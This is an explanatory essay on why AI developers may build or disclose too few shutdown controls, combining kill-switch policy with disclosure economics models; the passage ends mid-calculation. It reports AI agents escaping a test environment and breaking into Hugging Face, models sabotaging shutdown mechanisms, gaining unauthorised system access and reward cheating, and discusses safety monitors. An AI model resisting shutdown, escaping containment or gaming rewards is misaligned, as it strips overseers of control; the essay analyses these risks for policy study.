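# Why AI developers may underprovide visible shutdown controls and safety disclosures

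## Shutdown controls, safety disclosures and their audiences

A shutdown control is any means of pausing or stopping an AI system, from a stop button in an app to a company's power to halt a model on every machine that runs it. A safety disclosure is published or officially reported information about a system's risks, test results, safeguards or incidents. Both matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies largely decide for themselves which controls to build and how much to tell outsiders. A developer underprovides controls or disclosures when it builds or shows less of them than would be best after counting harm to everyone, including people who never bought the product.

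The issue has become more pressing with the spread of AI agents, which run code, browse the web, send messages and spend money with little supervision. An agent may mistakenly delete a file or place an order before anybody notices, whereas a chatbot's mistake produces a wrong answer.

### Three layers of shutdown control

The shutdown control most people have seen is the user's stop button, which halts one task on one account. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found a pause or stop mechanism for 20 of them. Two of the five browser agents in the survey, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun.

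Business customers instead need controls that an administrator can use, because their agents often start by themselves, when an email arrives or a database record changes, with no user present to stop them. Staufer and colleagues found that on some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a more precise tool from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) the agent needs to keep working.

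The developer sits above both and can stop a model for everyone or pause the training run for the next one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Congress had not passed by October 2026, would require this power to include stopping inference (running a trained model to produce output), ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down.

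Part of this layer evidently works, since a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it in an evening. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it removed the models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

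Withdrawing a model from customers is much easier than stopping everything the model has set in motion. An agent consists of a model, which produces instructions, and a conventional program, which carries them out. The two usually run on different companies' servers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, identifies six places where somebody could interrupt a running agent. Different parties control them, and none is enough alone.

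| Where the halt happens | Who usually controls it | What the halt fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| Connections to tools and services | Business running the agent | The program may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That business or its cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
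| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program continues with the requests it has already sent |
| The processors underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who buys chips, not how they run |
| Electric power | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

A halt at any of these points does not undo messages already sent or payments already made, and it does not stop copies of the model held by others. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot shut the model down on the computers of people who have downloaded them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a "full shutdown" capability, but Perez notes that the requirement covered only the training run, the model and the derivatives under the developer's control.

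A capable system may also resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The settings were contrived, and a model can resist only through actions that the surrounding program executes. Revoking that program's credentials stops it regardless of what the model produces, but someone must have the power to revoke them and know when to do so.

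### Incident capacity

To know when to stop and be able to act on it, a developer needs incident capacity, meaning the staff, monitoring, authority and rehearsed procedures to detect, stop, investigate and report an incident. OpenAI, for example, overhauled its response system after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An automated monitor now checks the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Axios reports that responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, while Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic if nobody resolves the alert in time. The difference matters because an automatic pause works even if the person on call doesn't respond.

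OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company could presumably have switched off its own test agents at any point during that day, but it lacked the alarm that would have prompted it to.

An AI system may also go unstopped because nobody has clear authority to intervene. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores usually had some means of intervening, but nobody had clear authority to use it. In cases involving physical harm or agents, the technical means was more often missing. These proportions are rough because the classification relies on the models' estimates of what could have happened.

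Safety disclosure starts when a company learns of an incident or a worrying test result. On 30 July 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Outsiders could then ask what had gone wrong and whether the company had fixed it.

### Underbuilding and undershowing

Washington's transit authority once fitted its escalators with emergency stop buttons but chose not to publicise them. Perez recounts that officials feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. A passenger who saw no sign might have wrongly concluded that the escalator had no button.

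Underbuilding, where a control does not exist, is easy to confuse with undershowing, where it exists but nobody outside the company can see it. Much commentary on AI developers infers that a company has no control because it has published nothing about one. Staufer and colleagues kept the two separate. Their coders wrote "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" only where they could confirm that a feature was absent. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Four agents that act autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n) had no documented way to stop them. These findings are strong evidence of undershowing but weak evidence of underbuilding, because the researchers read documents and did not systematically test the agents. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four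 of the 30 offered substantive comments.

Readers could make the same error with the published safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. Perez finds that none of the frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provides for halting a model that is already running. Anthropic used such a power in June, so its absence from a framework does not show that the developer lacks it. But that withdrawal of access proved only that Anthropic could cut off its customers, not that it could halt a determined agent inside its own network.

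Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, contains evidence of both failings. It describes two safety measures from earlier that year. In February, the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after signs that the model was learning to earn rewards by cheating. In April, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month while it repaired them. These were real and arguably creditable interventions, but Perez notes that Anthropic disclosed neither at the time. In the same post, the company concedes that its security evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several. Publicity would not have fixed this, because the other layers had not yet been built.

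Developers may build too few shutdown controls, or they may not show outsiders the controls they have. Inspection or a reporting duty can fix the lack of disclosure, but building more controls takes money and engineers' time. The two problems are connected because developers get no credit from outsiders for controls that outsiders cannot see, which gives them less reason to build them.

### Who is watching, and what they can do

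A developer that reveals bad news reveals it to several audiences at once, and each can respond in its own way.

Customers can leave one AI developer for another. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and nine explicitly let users choose among providers. For users of those nine, switching may take little more than a change of settings.

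Investors can sell their shares, decline to provide more money, or warn of safety problems themselves. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the June order began with a warning from Amazon, a partner and investor in Anthropic, about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Cybersecurity experts later disputed the warning, but by then it had set off a 20-day confrontation between Anthropic and the government.

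Perez explains that the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The June episode suggests that such powers can be blunt. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. If its account is right, disclosing that general weakness did little to protect the company when somebody found a specific jailbreak.

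Lawmakers can write new rules, and they use companies' own admissions to argue for them. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a day after OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in. In an August interview republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), one of the sponsors cited the continuing hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass the bill that year. The bill would let the government fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied a shutdown order.

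Courts can award damages or order a company to stop an activity. Families have brought wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT. In such a suit, a developer's test report may become evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

Rivals are interested in disclosures partly for what they reveal about a competitor. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of how a company uses its models internally could expose its working methods and research strategy. A rival may also speed up when it learns how far ahead a competitor is, or may point to a competitor's weak safeguards to excuse weak safeguards of its own.

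The public can withdraw its trust and press politicians to act, and its most demanding members are outside experts who read the technical reports closely. A risk report from Anthropic on Mythos Preview acknowledged errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Redwood Research's post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised one kind of training error. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning that monitors rely on to catch misbehaviour.) A developer that published less would give such critics less material.

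These audiences can also reward openness. Charnock and colleagues expect developers that disclose their safeguards to earn more trust than those that say nothing. They also report a concern from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that a company required to publish its findings may choose not to investigate thoroughly. That would be worse than disclosing too little, because nobody inside or outside the company would have the information.

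### The security reason for secrecy

Developers are justified in withholding some safety information. A description of exactly how a monitor works, or of which attacks got past it in testing, would help anyone who wants to defeat it, including a misaligned AI model. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish methods of shaping a model's behaviour in training, which developers can usually describe safely, from the specific safeguards that catch attackers or misbehaving models.

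Security specialists have argued for well over a century about whether to keep a system's design secret. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) grant that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a company that keeps outsiders away loses people who might have found it before an attacker did. The usual compromise is graded disclosure, in which a researcher tells the company privately and gives it time to repair the flaw before publishing.

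AI developers could similarly give the public a summary and give regulators or trusted evaluators the details. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would exempt what companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. So security can justify withholding the design of a monitor, but it is a poor reason for refusing to say whether a monitor exists, whether anyone independent has tested it, or whether an incident took place. A company with weak safeguards can also give the same security explanation as a company with strong ones, and most outsiders cannot tell them apart.

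### The question and the evidence

Frontier developers may have reason to build less shutdown control and incident capacity, and to disclose less about safety, than would be best for everyone. Whether they do depends largely on how their audiences interpret silence. Economic theory predicts "unraveling", in which people take silence as a sign of bad news, so every firm except the worst discloses. If that held for AI, the problem of developers showing too little would largely correct itself.

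Several kinds of evidence bear on whether AI developers underprovide visible shutdown controls and safety disclosures. In laboratory experiments, the researcher knows exactly what each participant held back. Product recalls involve real companies and real money, and investigators can sometimes establish afterwards what a manufacturer knew and when. Studies of warning labels and visible safety features measure how buyers react to a reminder of danger. Where disclosure laws exist, researchers can compare what firms revealed before and after the laws required it. The record of AI developers themselves is the most direct evidence, but it is short and omits incidents that developers successfully concealed.

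## Why silence should count as bad news, and when it does not

A company that can prove something good about its product at no cost will normally do so, so customers have reason to suspect that a company offering no proof has nothing good to prove. Jin, Luca and Martin, writing for VoxEU, illustrate this inference with a restaurant that has a B for hygiene. Restaurants with an A will post their grade. If the B restaurant posts nothing, diners will group it with the Cs and worse, so it posts its grade too. The C restaurants then face the same choice, and this unraveling continues until only the worst restaurants stay silent.

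The idea goes back at least to a 1978 note by the economist Kip Viscusi on quality certification. Grossman and Hart applied it to company takeovers in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (1980), and two papers published in 1981 gave it the general form that economists still use.

### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He may not lie, but he may say nothing or be vague. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" on the label should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have made more money by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty.

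Safety scores work the same way. Suppose an independent test gives each AI developer a score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, all equally likely, and customers pay more for a developer's product the higher they expect the developer's score to be. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it for free, but cannot fake it.

| Scores of the developers still silent | Score customers expect from a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
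|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 75 and 100 |
| 0, 25, 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0, 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |

At first, a developer that scored 50 gains nothing by publishing, because customers already assume silent developers scored 50. Once the developers with 75 and 100 have published, customers expect only 25 from the rest, so the developer with 50 does better by publishing too. The process stops when only the developer with 0 is silent, and customers can then infer its score.

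These rounds are steps in reasoning, and customers who follow them all will value silence at 0 from the start. Grossman stresses that they need no previous experience of the seller to do so.

He starts his general proof by supposing that two sellers of different quality make the same statement, or both say nothing. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they pay both a price between what the two products are worth. The better seller therefore gets less than its product is worth, and could get the full value by proving its quality. So it would never have chosen to say the same thing as the worse seller.

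The proof does not depend on competition. Grossman considered a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, since that seller has the most to gain from misleading people. He found that even this seller discloses everything. This matters for AI because a developer that is first with a new capability may have no direct rival for a while.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data he holds about his product. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, a response Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by reporting everything.

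Milgrom also asked what happens if the buyer can take in only a few results. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that every other result is no better than the worst he has seen. A developer might run 40 safety tests and describe five in its launch announcement. Readers who know there were 40 should assume that the other 35 went no better than the weakest of the five. Selective reporting like this doesn't deceive readers, provided they know how many tests were run.

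### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Unraveling requires that the audience can check what the firm discloses and that disclosure costs the firm nothing. The audience must also know that the firm has the information, have thought of the risk, and be suspicious of a firm that keeps quiet. Finally, everybody must agree on which results are better. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter give a similar but shorter list in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*.

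Some safety claims are easy to check. Anyone with an account can count how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Other claims are too vague for anyone to verify, such as "Our safeguards are robust" or Grossman's example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. A claim that a company can halt any agent on its network within a minute is precise, but only someone inside the company could watch the drill that would confirm it. In Grossman's model, buyers treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing.

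Grossman suggests that a warranty can replace disclosure when quality is too hard to describe or check. A carmaker cannot easily prove that its cars are well built, but it can promise to pay if they break down, and buyers should distrust a maker that offers less than full coverage. AI developers could offer warranties for ordinary losses such as deleted files. Warranties would work poorly for the gravest risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and most victims would not be its customers.

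How much a disclosure hurts the developer depends on what it reveals. Saying that a monitor exists does almost no harm, but explaining how it works may help attackers and rivals, and publishing an unfavourable test report may help somebody suing the company.

Outsiders often do not know what information a developer has. They can assume that it tested a new model, but they rarely know which tests it ran, and a company may be unaware of an incident on its servers if no alarm goes off. Outsiders can be much more confident that a developer has information about its shutdown controls. It almost certainly knows whether it has built a way to halt its agents, although it may not know whether the control works until it has rehearsed using it.

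Awareness and scepticism vary with the audience. Regulators and the researchers who read technical reports closely know what to look for and notice when it is missing. Someone who asks a browser agent to book a flight may not know that a web page can contain hidden instructions to the agent, and so will not wonder why the company has published nothing about them.

The assumption that everyone agrees on what counts as good news probably fails most often. A high score on a test of hacking ability worries a regulator but attracts a cybersecurity firm. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's notes for students at Stanford, describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which a firm may reveal only middling results, because its best results would prompt somebody else to act against it. A developer with an alarmingly capable model could be in that position. Even a stop button is ambiguous,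 since some people may take it as a sign that the product is dangerous.

Economists have worked out how much silence to expect when particular assumptions fail. In the simplest case, firms' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the audience pays each firm an amount equal to the quality it expects. Firms below some quality threshold, t, stay silent. If all the others disclose, the average quality of the silent firms is t/2.

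### When disclosure is costly

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, c. A firm of quality x that discloses is left with x − c, while a silent firm gets t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.1, firms below 0.2 stay silent and the audience values a silent firm at 0.1. A firm at exactly 0.2 also ends up with 0.1 after paying to disclose, so it is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Once the cost reaches 0.5, even the best firm gains nothing from disclosing, and no firm discloses.

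The audience judges silent firms correctly on average, but it cannot tell a firm at 0.19 from one at 0.01. How much it should infer from silence depends on the cost of disclosure. If confirming that a monitor exists costs a developer 0.02, only the worst 4% have reason to stay silent, so silence is strong evidence against a developer. If describing the monitor's design costs 0.3, 60% will withhold it, including some with better-than-average monitors.

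One reason a developer may withhold good news is that disclosing it would help rivals. Smith suggests asking whether good news for a firm is also good news for its competitors. Suppose a developer finds a cheap training method that stops agents from deleting files by mistake. Publishing the method would impress customers but also let rivals copy it, so the developer may keep it private. If the good news is only that its model passed a test that rival models failed, the developer has good reason to publish the result.

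A developer that shares a safety method loses an advantage over its rivals, but the public gains because the rivals' products become safer. Developers that consider only their own interests will therefore share fewer safety methods than would be best for everyone. This reasoning does not apply to descriptions that help attackers, because publishing them would also harm the public.

Smith also concludes that before a firm knows its own quality, it would prefer to commit to permanent silence, which may help explain why companies adopt general policies of saying little. Disclosure raises the price that good firms get and lowers the price that bad ones get, so the average price stays the same and the money spent on disclosing is wasted for the firm. A firm is tempted to disclose only after a good result.

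In the simple model, every firm has the same cost of disclosure, which is unrealistic for AI. Legal risk falls mainly on developers with bad results, because their test reports would interest a claimant's lawyer most. The weakest developers therefore have an extra reason to stay silent.

### When outsiders cannot tell whether the firm knows

Companies also withhold information that would cost them nothing to reveal and be of no use to a rival. Dye (1985) proposed an explanation in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988) developed it in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. The explanation is that investors cannot tell whether silent managers have bad news or no news.

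Suppose a firm learns its own quality with probability p, and cannot prove its ignorance if it learns nothing. Two groups are then silent. Ignorant firms make up a share 1 − p of all firms, and their average quality is 1/2. Informed firms with bad news make up a share pt, and their average quality is t/2. The audience values silence at the weighted average of the two groups, and a firm at the threshold must do equally well by disclosing:

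t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. If s is the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

t = s/(1 + s).

When outsiders think there is an even chance that the firm is informed (p = 0.5), t is 0.41, so the 41% of informed firms with the worst results withhold them. When p is 0.9, t falls to 0.24. Even when outsiders are 99% sure that the firm is informed, the worst 9% of informed firms can still withhold theirs.

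When p = 0.9, a small amount of doubt protects firms with bad news. The audience knows that about two-thirds of the silent firms are hiding something and the rest are ignorant, but it cannot tell which are which. It therefore values every silent firm at 0.24, although the ones hiding bad news average only 0.12. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that extreme scepticism would be a mistake here, because some silent sellers have nothing to report.

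This model fits AI safety testing well. Every serious developer runs the best-known public benchmarks, so p is close to 1 and a missing score looks bad. But outsiders may not know whether a developer has tested whether its model would disable a monitor. If they put p at one in two, a developer that ran the test and got a poor result can usually withhold it without much damage to its reputation. As p approaches zero, the threshold approaches 0.5, and nearly every developer with a below-average result can hide it.

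Smith thinks the model suits drug companies, because outsiders cannot predict when their trial results will arrive. He is less convinced that it explains why managers withhold earnings forecasts, since managers always know something about their earnings. An AI developer's test results resemble drug trial results, but the existence of a shutdown control is closer to earnings. If a developer doesn't say whether it can stop its agents, ignorance is not a plausible explanation.

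Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter applied the same reasoning to information about risk. In their model, managers who know how variable their firm's future cash flows are disclose low risks and withhold high ones, and they withhold less when investors are more confident that managers know the risk. When managers must first pay to measure the risk, they disclose it only if the measurement is cheap enough and the risk turns out to be low enough, so a silent firm may have chosen not to measure its risk.

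A firm will probably withhold less if outsiders know whether it has the information, even if they do not know what the information is. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, studied investors who sometimes discover whether a firm has received news. The more likely they are to discover this, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it. A list of the tests a developer had run, without the scores, would put similar pressure on the developer to publish the scores.

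### When people take silence at face value

In the models so far, the audience reasons correctly about the firm's motives. A naive audience knows that information is missing but does not infer that it is probably unfavourable. When naive people see no score, they assume an average one.

Let n be the naive share of the audience. Naive people value a silent firm at 1/2 and sceptical people value it at t/2. If the price is the average of everyone's valuations, a firm at the threshold satisfies

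t = n/2 + (1 − n)t/2, which gives t = n/(1 + n).

If a fifth of the audience is naive, the worst 17% of firms stay silent, and if half of it is naive, the worst third do. Even if everyone were naive, only half the firms would stay silent, because a firm that is better than average gains by proving it.

In this model, people are misled. Silent firms' products sell for t, but their average quality is t/2, so people pay twice what the products are worth on average. But when disclosure is costly, or when outsiders cannot tell whether a firm knows its quality, people price silent firms' products correctly on average. Laboratory experiments, including some by Jin, Luca and Martin, have found that many people are not sceptical enough about silence.

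Averaging everyone's valuations makes sense for a share price, or for a subscription that millions of people buy at one price. It is less suitable for a regulator, which makes one decision for everyone. If a few sceptical officials use their power to demand documents, they may matter more than millions of trusting users.

Safer companies may not have an interest in teaching naive customers to be suspicious. In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, Daughety and Reinganum (2006) modelled a firm that knows how safe its product is and can either pay to disclose this or let customers guess from the price. They found that a small fraction of customers who always buy as if the product were very safe raises profits for safer and less safe products alike, and weakens the incentive to disclose. If AI customers behave this way, a careful developer also profits from their optimism and may not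 correct it.

### When people have not thought of the risk

An audience that has never considered a risk learns nothing from a company's silence about it. Li, Peitz and Zhao, in *Worried about Adverse Product Effects?*, distinguish this unawareness from ordinary uncertainty. A person who is uncertain whether an agent might leak her emails can notice that the company has said nothing about it, but she won't notice if the possibility has never occurred to her.

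A firm that discloses a safety score of 0.8 improves a naive customer's opinion of its product, because he had assumed the score was 0.5. But the same disclosure lowers an unaware customer's opinion, because she had assumed there was no safety problem to measure and now has a reason to worry.

A small change to the naive-audience model shows how much this matters. Let u be the share of the audience that is unaware, and suppose these people value a silent firm at 1, as though it were perfectly safe, until a disclosure alerts them. The rest are sceptical. A firm at the threshold then satisfies t = u + (1 − u)t/2, which gives t = 2u/(1 + u). If a fifth of the audience is unaware, a third of firms stay silent, about twice as many as when a fifth is naive. If the whole audience is unaware, even the safest firms stay silent.

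Li, Peitz and Zhao (2016), in *Information disclosure and consumer awareness*, studied a monopolist facing a mixture of aware and unaware customers. They found that a larger unaware share makes disclosure less likely, but that a firm discloses more when it can target the information at people who are already aware, because it can then reassure them without alarming anyone else. An AI developer may therefore disclose a risk fully in a long technical report, which reaches the experts who would otherwise assume the worst, while telling the ordinary users of its app almost nothing.

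Competition does not guarantee disclosure, even though a safer firm might win customers by raising the subject. *Unaware consumers and disclosure of deficiencies* (Schmitt and Bruckner, 2023) shows that two competing firms can both remain silent. In its model, some customers know that products may have deficiencies, and only some of those customers have the expertise to work out how serious the deficiencies are. An earlier version (Schmitt and Bruckner, 2022) also shows that stronger competition does not always increase the incentive to disclose.

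One reason is that a warning about a rival's product may put people off the whole category. Suppose two companies each have 50 customers for their browser agents, and the safer company publicises the danger of hidden instructions on web pages. If 40 of the 100 customers give up browser agents altogether, the safer company could win 45 of the remaining 60 and still have fewer customers than before. In *Vertically differentiated duopoly with unaware consumers*, Li, Peitz and Zhao find that information stays hidden only if disclosing it would shrink the market. Even then, whether firms disclose it depends on how intense the competition is, how much the two products differ in safety, and whether the firms set their prices before or after disclosing.

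Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson gave another reason why firms may stay silent in their 2006 work on hidden product attributes. A hotel may advertise a cheap room and make its profit on the minibar and the telephone. If a rival paid to warn travellers about this, those who listened would still book the cheap room and bring their own drinks, so the rival would gain no guests. Similarly, a business that learns from one developer's advertising that AI agents need close supervision might buy a cheaper agent from a competitor and build its own safeguards around it.

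Firms may also fear that better-informed customers will bargain harder. *Strategic Information Disclosure* finds that when products differ in several respects and customers want different things, even a high-quality firm may conceal its quality when disclosure is free. Informed customers become more sensitive to price, and the resulting price competition lowers every firm's profits. This could apply to AI models if published safety scores showed customers that they could safely switch to a cheaper one.

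### Who should be expected to hide what

Developers will probably publish their results on well-known tests unless they did badly, because readers will notice if those results are missing. They can more safely hide poor results from tests they devised themselves. The same is true of near-misses, events that caused no incident but could foreseeably have caused one, because outsiders have no reason to suspect that a particular near-miss took place. An incident with an outside victim is harder to hide, since the victim may report it first.

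A developer that will not say whether it has a safeguard should arouse suspicion only if its customers care about the answer. Staufer and colleagues found four autonomous agents with no documented way to stop them. If customers had been asking about stop mechanisms, any maker that had one would probably have documented it. The missing documentation would then be good evidence that the mechanism did not exist, but it would be weak evidence if customers had never thought to ask.

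Developers are likely to be most uniformly silent about risks that the public has not heard of. The safest developer has no more reason than the others to mention them, so outsiders cannot identify the worst developers by who keeps quiet.

Companies often volunteer bad news, which these models do not easily explain. Smith cites research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that managers issue unfavourable forecasts more often than standard disclosure models can account for. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news for too long. Both motives could apply to Anthropic's report in July 2026 that its models had broken into real computer systems. The owners of those systems might also have discovered the intrusions themselves, which would have made silence riskier.

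Silence also affects how much safety a developer builds. If every firm disclosed its score, a firm could charge more each time it improved. A firm below the disclosure threshold stays silent and gets the same price whatever its score, so it earns nothing by improving unless it crosses the threshold. When outsiders think there is an even chance that a developer has tested its model, the threshold is 0.41. A developer that raised its score from 0.05 to 0.40 would make its product far safer but could not charge more for it.

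## When a shutdown control looks like a sign of danger

A high safety score is good news about a product. A shutdown control is harder to interpret, because it reduces the harm the product can do but may also indicate that the developer expects harm. A business that finds an emergency stop on a new AI agent may be reassured, or may wonder whether the developer has seen the agent do something dangerous.

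*The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, a study of how people react to precautions against mobile phone radiation, began with two possibilities. Precautions might reassure people by increasing their trust in whoever manages the risk, or people might take the precautions as a sign that the risk is real.

The unraveling argument does not clearly predict whether developers will show that they have a shutdown control. Showing one benefits a developer only if outsiders think better of developers that have one, and they may not, because the safest developer may need it least.

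### Models in which protection reveals risk

The closest published model concerns maternity leave. *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency* (Aghion and Hermalin, 1990) considers a job applicant who knows better than the employer how likely she is to become pregnant. The employer will pay more for someone who is unlikely to take leave, so an applicant who expects no children can ask for a higher wage and no leave. An applicant who does expect children may ask for the same terms, because requesting leave would reveal that she expects them. Both can end up with less leave than is efficient.

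A developer that leaves out a stop button may resemble the applicant who doesn't ask for maternity leave. The main difference is that leave costs the employer money, whereas a stop button protects the customer, so customers may want the button even if it makes them think worse of the product.

Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, reached a related result about contracts in general. When clauses are costly to draft or enforce, leaving one out can be a signal, and contracts have more gaps than they would if both sides had the same information.

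*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) explains when an action conveys bad news. In its model, a manager knows how unpleasant a task is and a worker has only a rough idea. The manager offers a larger bonus for an unpleasant task because she worries that the worker will refuse it, and the worker infers from a large bonus that the task is unpleasant. The paper cites a survey of Swiss cantons that were possible sites for a nuclear waste repository, in which support for hosting it fell by half when the government offered compensation.

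This inference makes sense only if the better-informed party is more likely to act when the news is bad. Otherwise the action can be a good sign, as when a manager gives more freedom to the employees she thinks are most able. A shutdown control is a bad sign only if developers with dangerous products are more eager to install one. They may well be, since the control would prevent more accidents in their products. The model fits shutdown controls less well in another respect, because a control makes a product safer, while a bonus doesn't make a task more pleasant.

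Daughety and Reinganum's work on safety signalling is a looser fit, because their models include no protective device and the signal is the price. *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1995) models a monopolist whose customers cannot see how safe its product is and try to infer this from its price. In their later model, the inference depends on who pays for injuries. If customers bear most of the cost, a safer product is more expensive to supply and a high price indicates safety. If the firm bears most of it, a safer product can be cheaper to supply, and a low price usually indicates safety. A change in liability can therefore reverse the meaning of the same action.

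Attackers may also take a visible safeguard as a sign of weakness. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied a government that must protect several sites and knows which are weakest. Spending more on a weak site protects it but may show a terrorist where to strike, so the government may do best to ignore differences in vulnerability when it divides its budget.

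### An illustration

None of these models describes a shutdown control exactly, but a small example with invented numbers combines their main elements. Suppose an AI product is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% risk of a serious accident, and only the developer knows which. The developer loses 1 unit of sales and goodwill for each percentage point of risk that the audience perceives.

A visible shutdown control costs the developer 0.05 units and reduces its accident costs by 0.08 units if the risk is low and 0.8 if it is high. The control is therefore worth having in both cases, with a net gain of 0.03 units for a low-risk developer and 0.75 for a high-risk one.

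Assume for now that the audience does not believe the control reduces the risk at all. The table shows each developer's total payoff.

| What the audience knows or assumes | Low risk, with control | Low risk, without | High risk, with control | High risk, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the true risk | −0.97 | −1 | −9.25 | −10 |
| A control means high risk | −9.97 | −5.5 | −9.25 | −5.5 |
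| A missing control means high risk | −5.47 | −10 | −4.75 | −10 |

If the audience knows the true risk, both developers install the control, because it saves them money and cannot change anyone's opinion of the product.

If the risk is hidden and the audience takes a control as a sign of high risk, neither developer installs it. A high-risk developer with the control loses 10 units of reputation and gains 0.75, for a total of −9.25. Without the control, it looks the same as a low-risk developer, so the audience assumes the average risk of 5.5% and the developer gets −5.5. A low-risk developer has even less reason to install the control, since it would lose 4.5 more units of reputation to gain 0.03.

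This result holds only if reputation matters much more than the direct savings. The high-risk developer would still install the control if it lost less than a sixth of a unit for each percentage point of perceived risk.

For a control to look like a sign of danger, it must also be worth more to the high-risk developer than to the low-risk one, which is Bénabou and Tirole's condition. This may not hold if the dangerous product comes from a badly run company that would struggle to operate a control. In this example, though, the control would signal low risk only if it cost the high-risk developer more than 0.77 units, about 15 times what it costs the low-risk one.

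### How much credit the control gets

Real audiences probably believe that a shutdown control does some good. A control's credited effectiveness is the share of the risk that the audience believes it removes. If the audience believes that a developer is high-risk but that its control removes half the risk, the audience perceives a risk of 5%. The high-risk developer then gets −5 + 0.75 = −4.25, which is better than the −5.5 it would get without the control.

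If e is the credited effectiveness, the high-risk developer breaks even when

10(1 − e) − 0.75 = 5.5, which gives e = 0.375.

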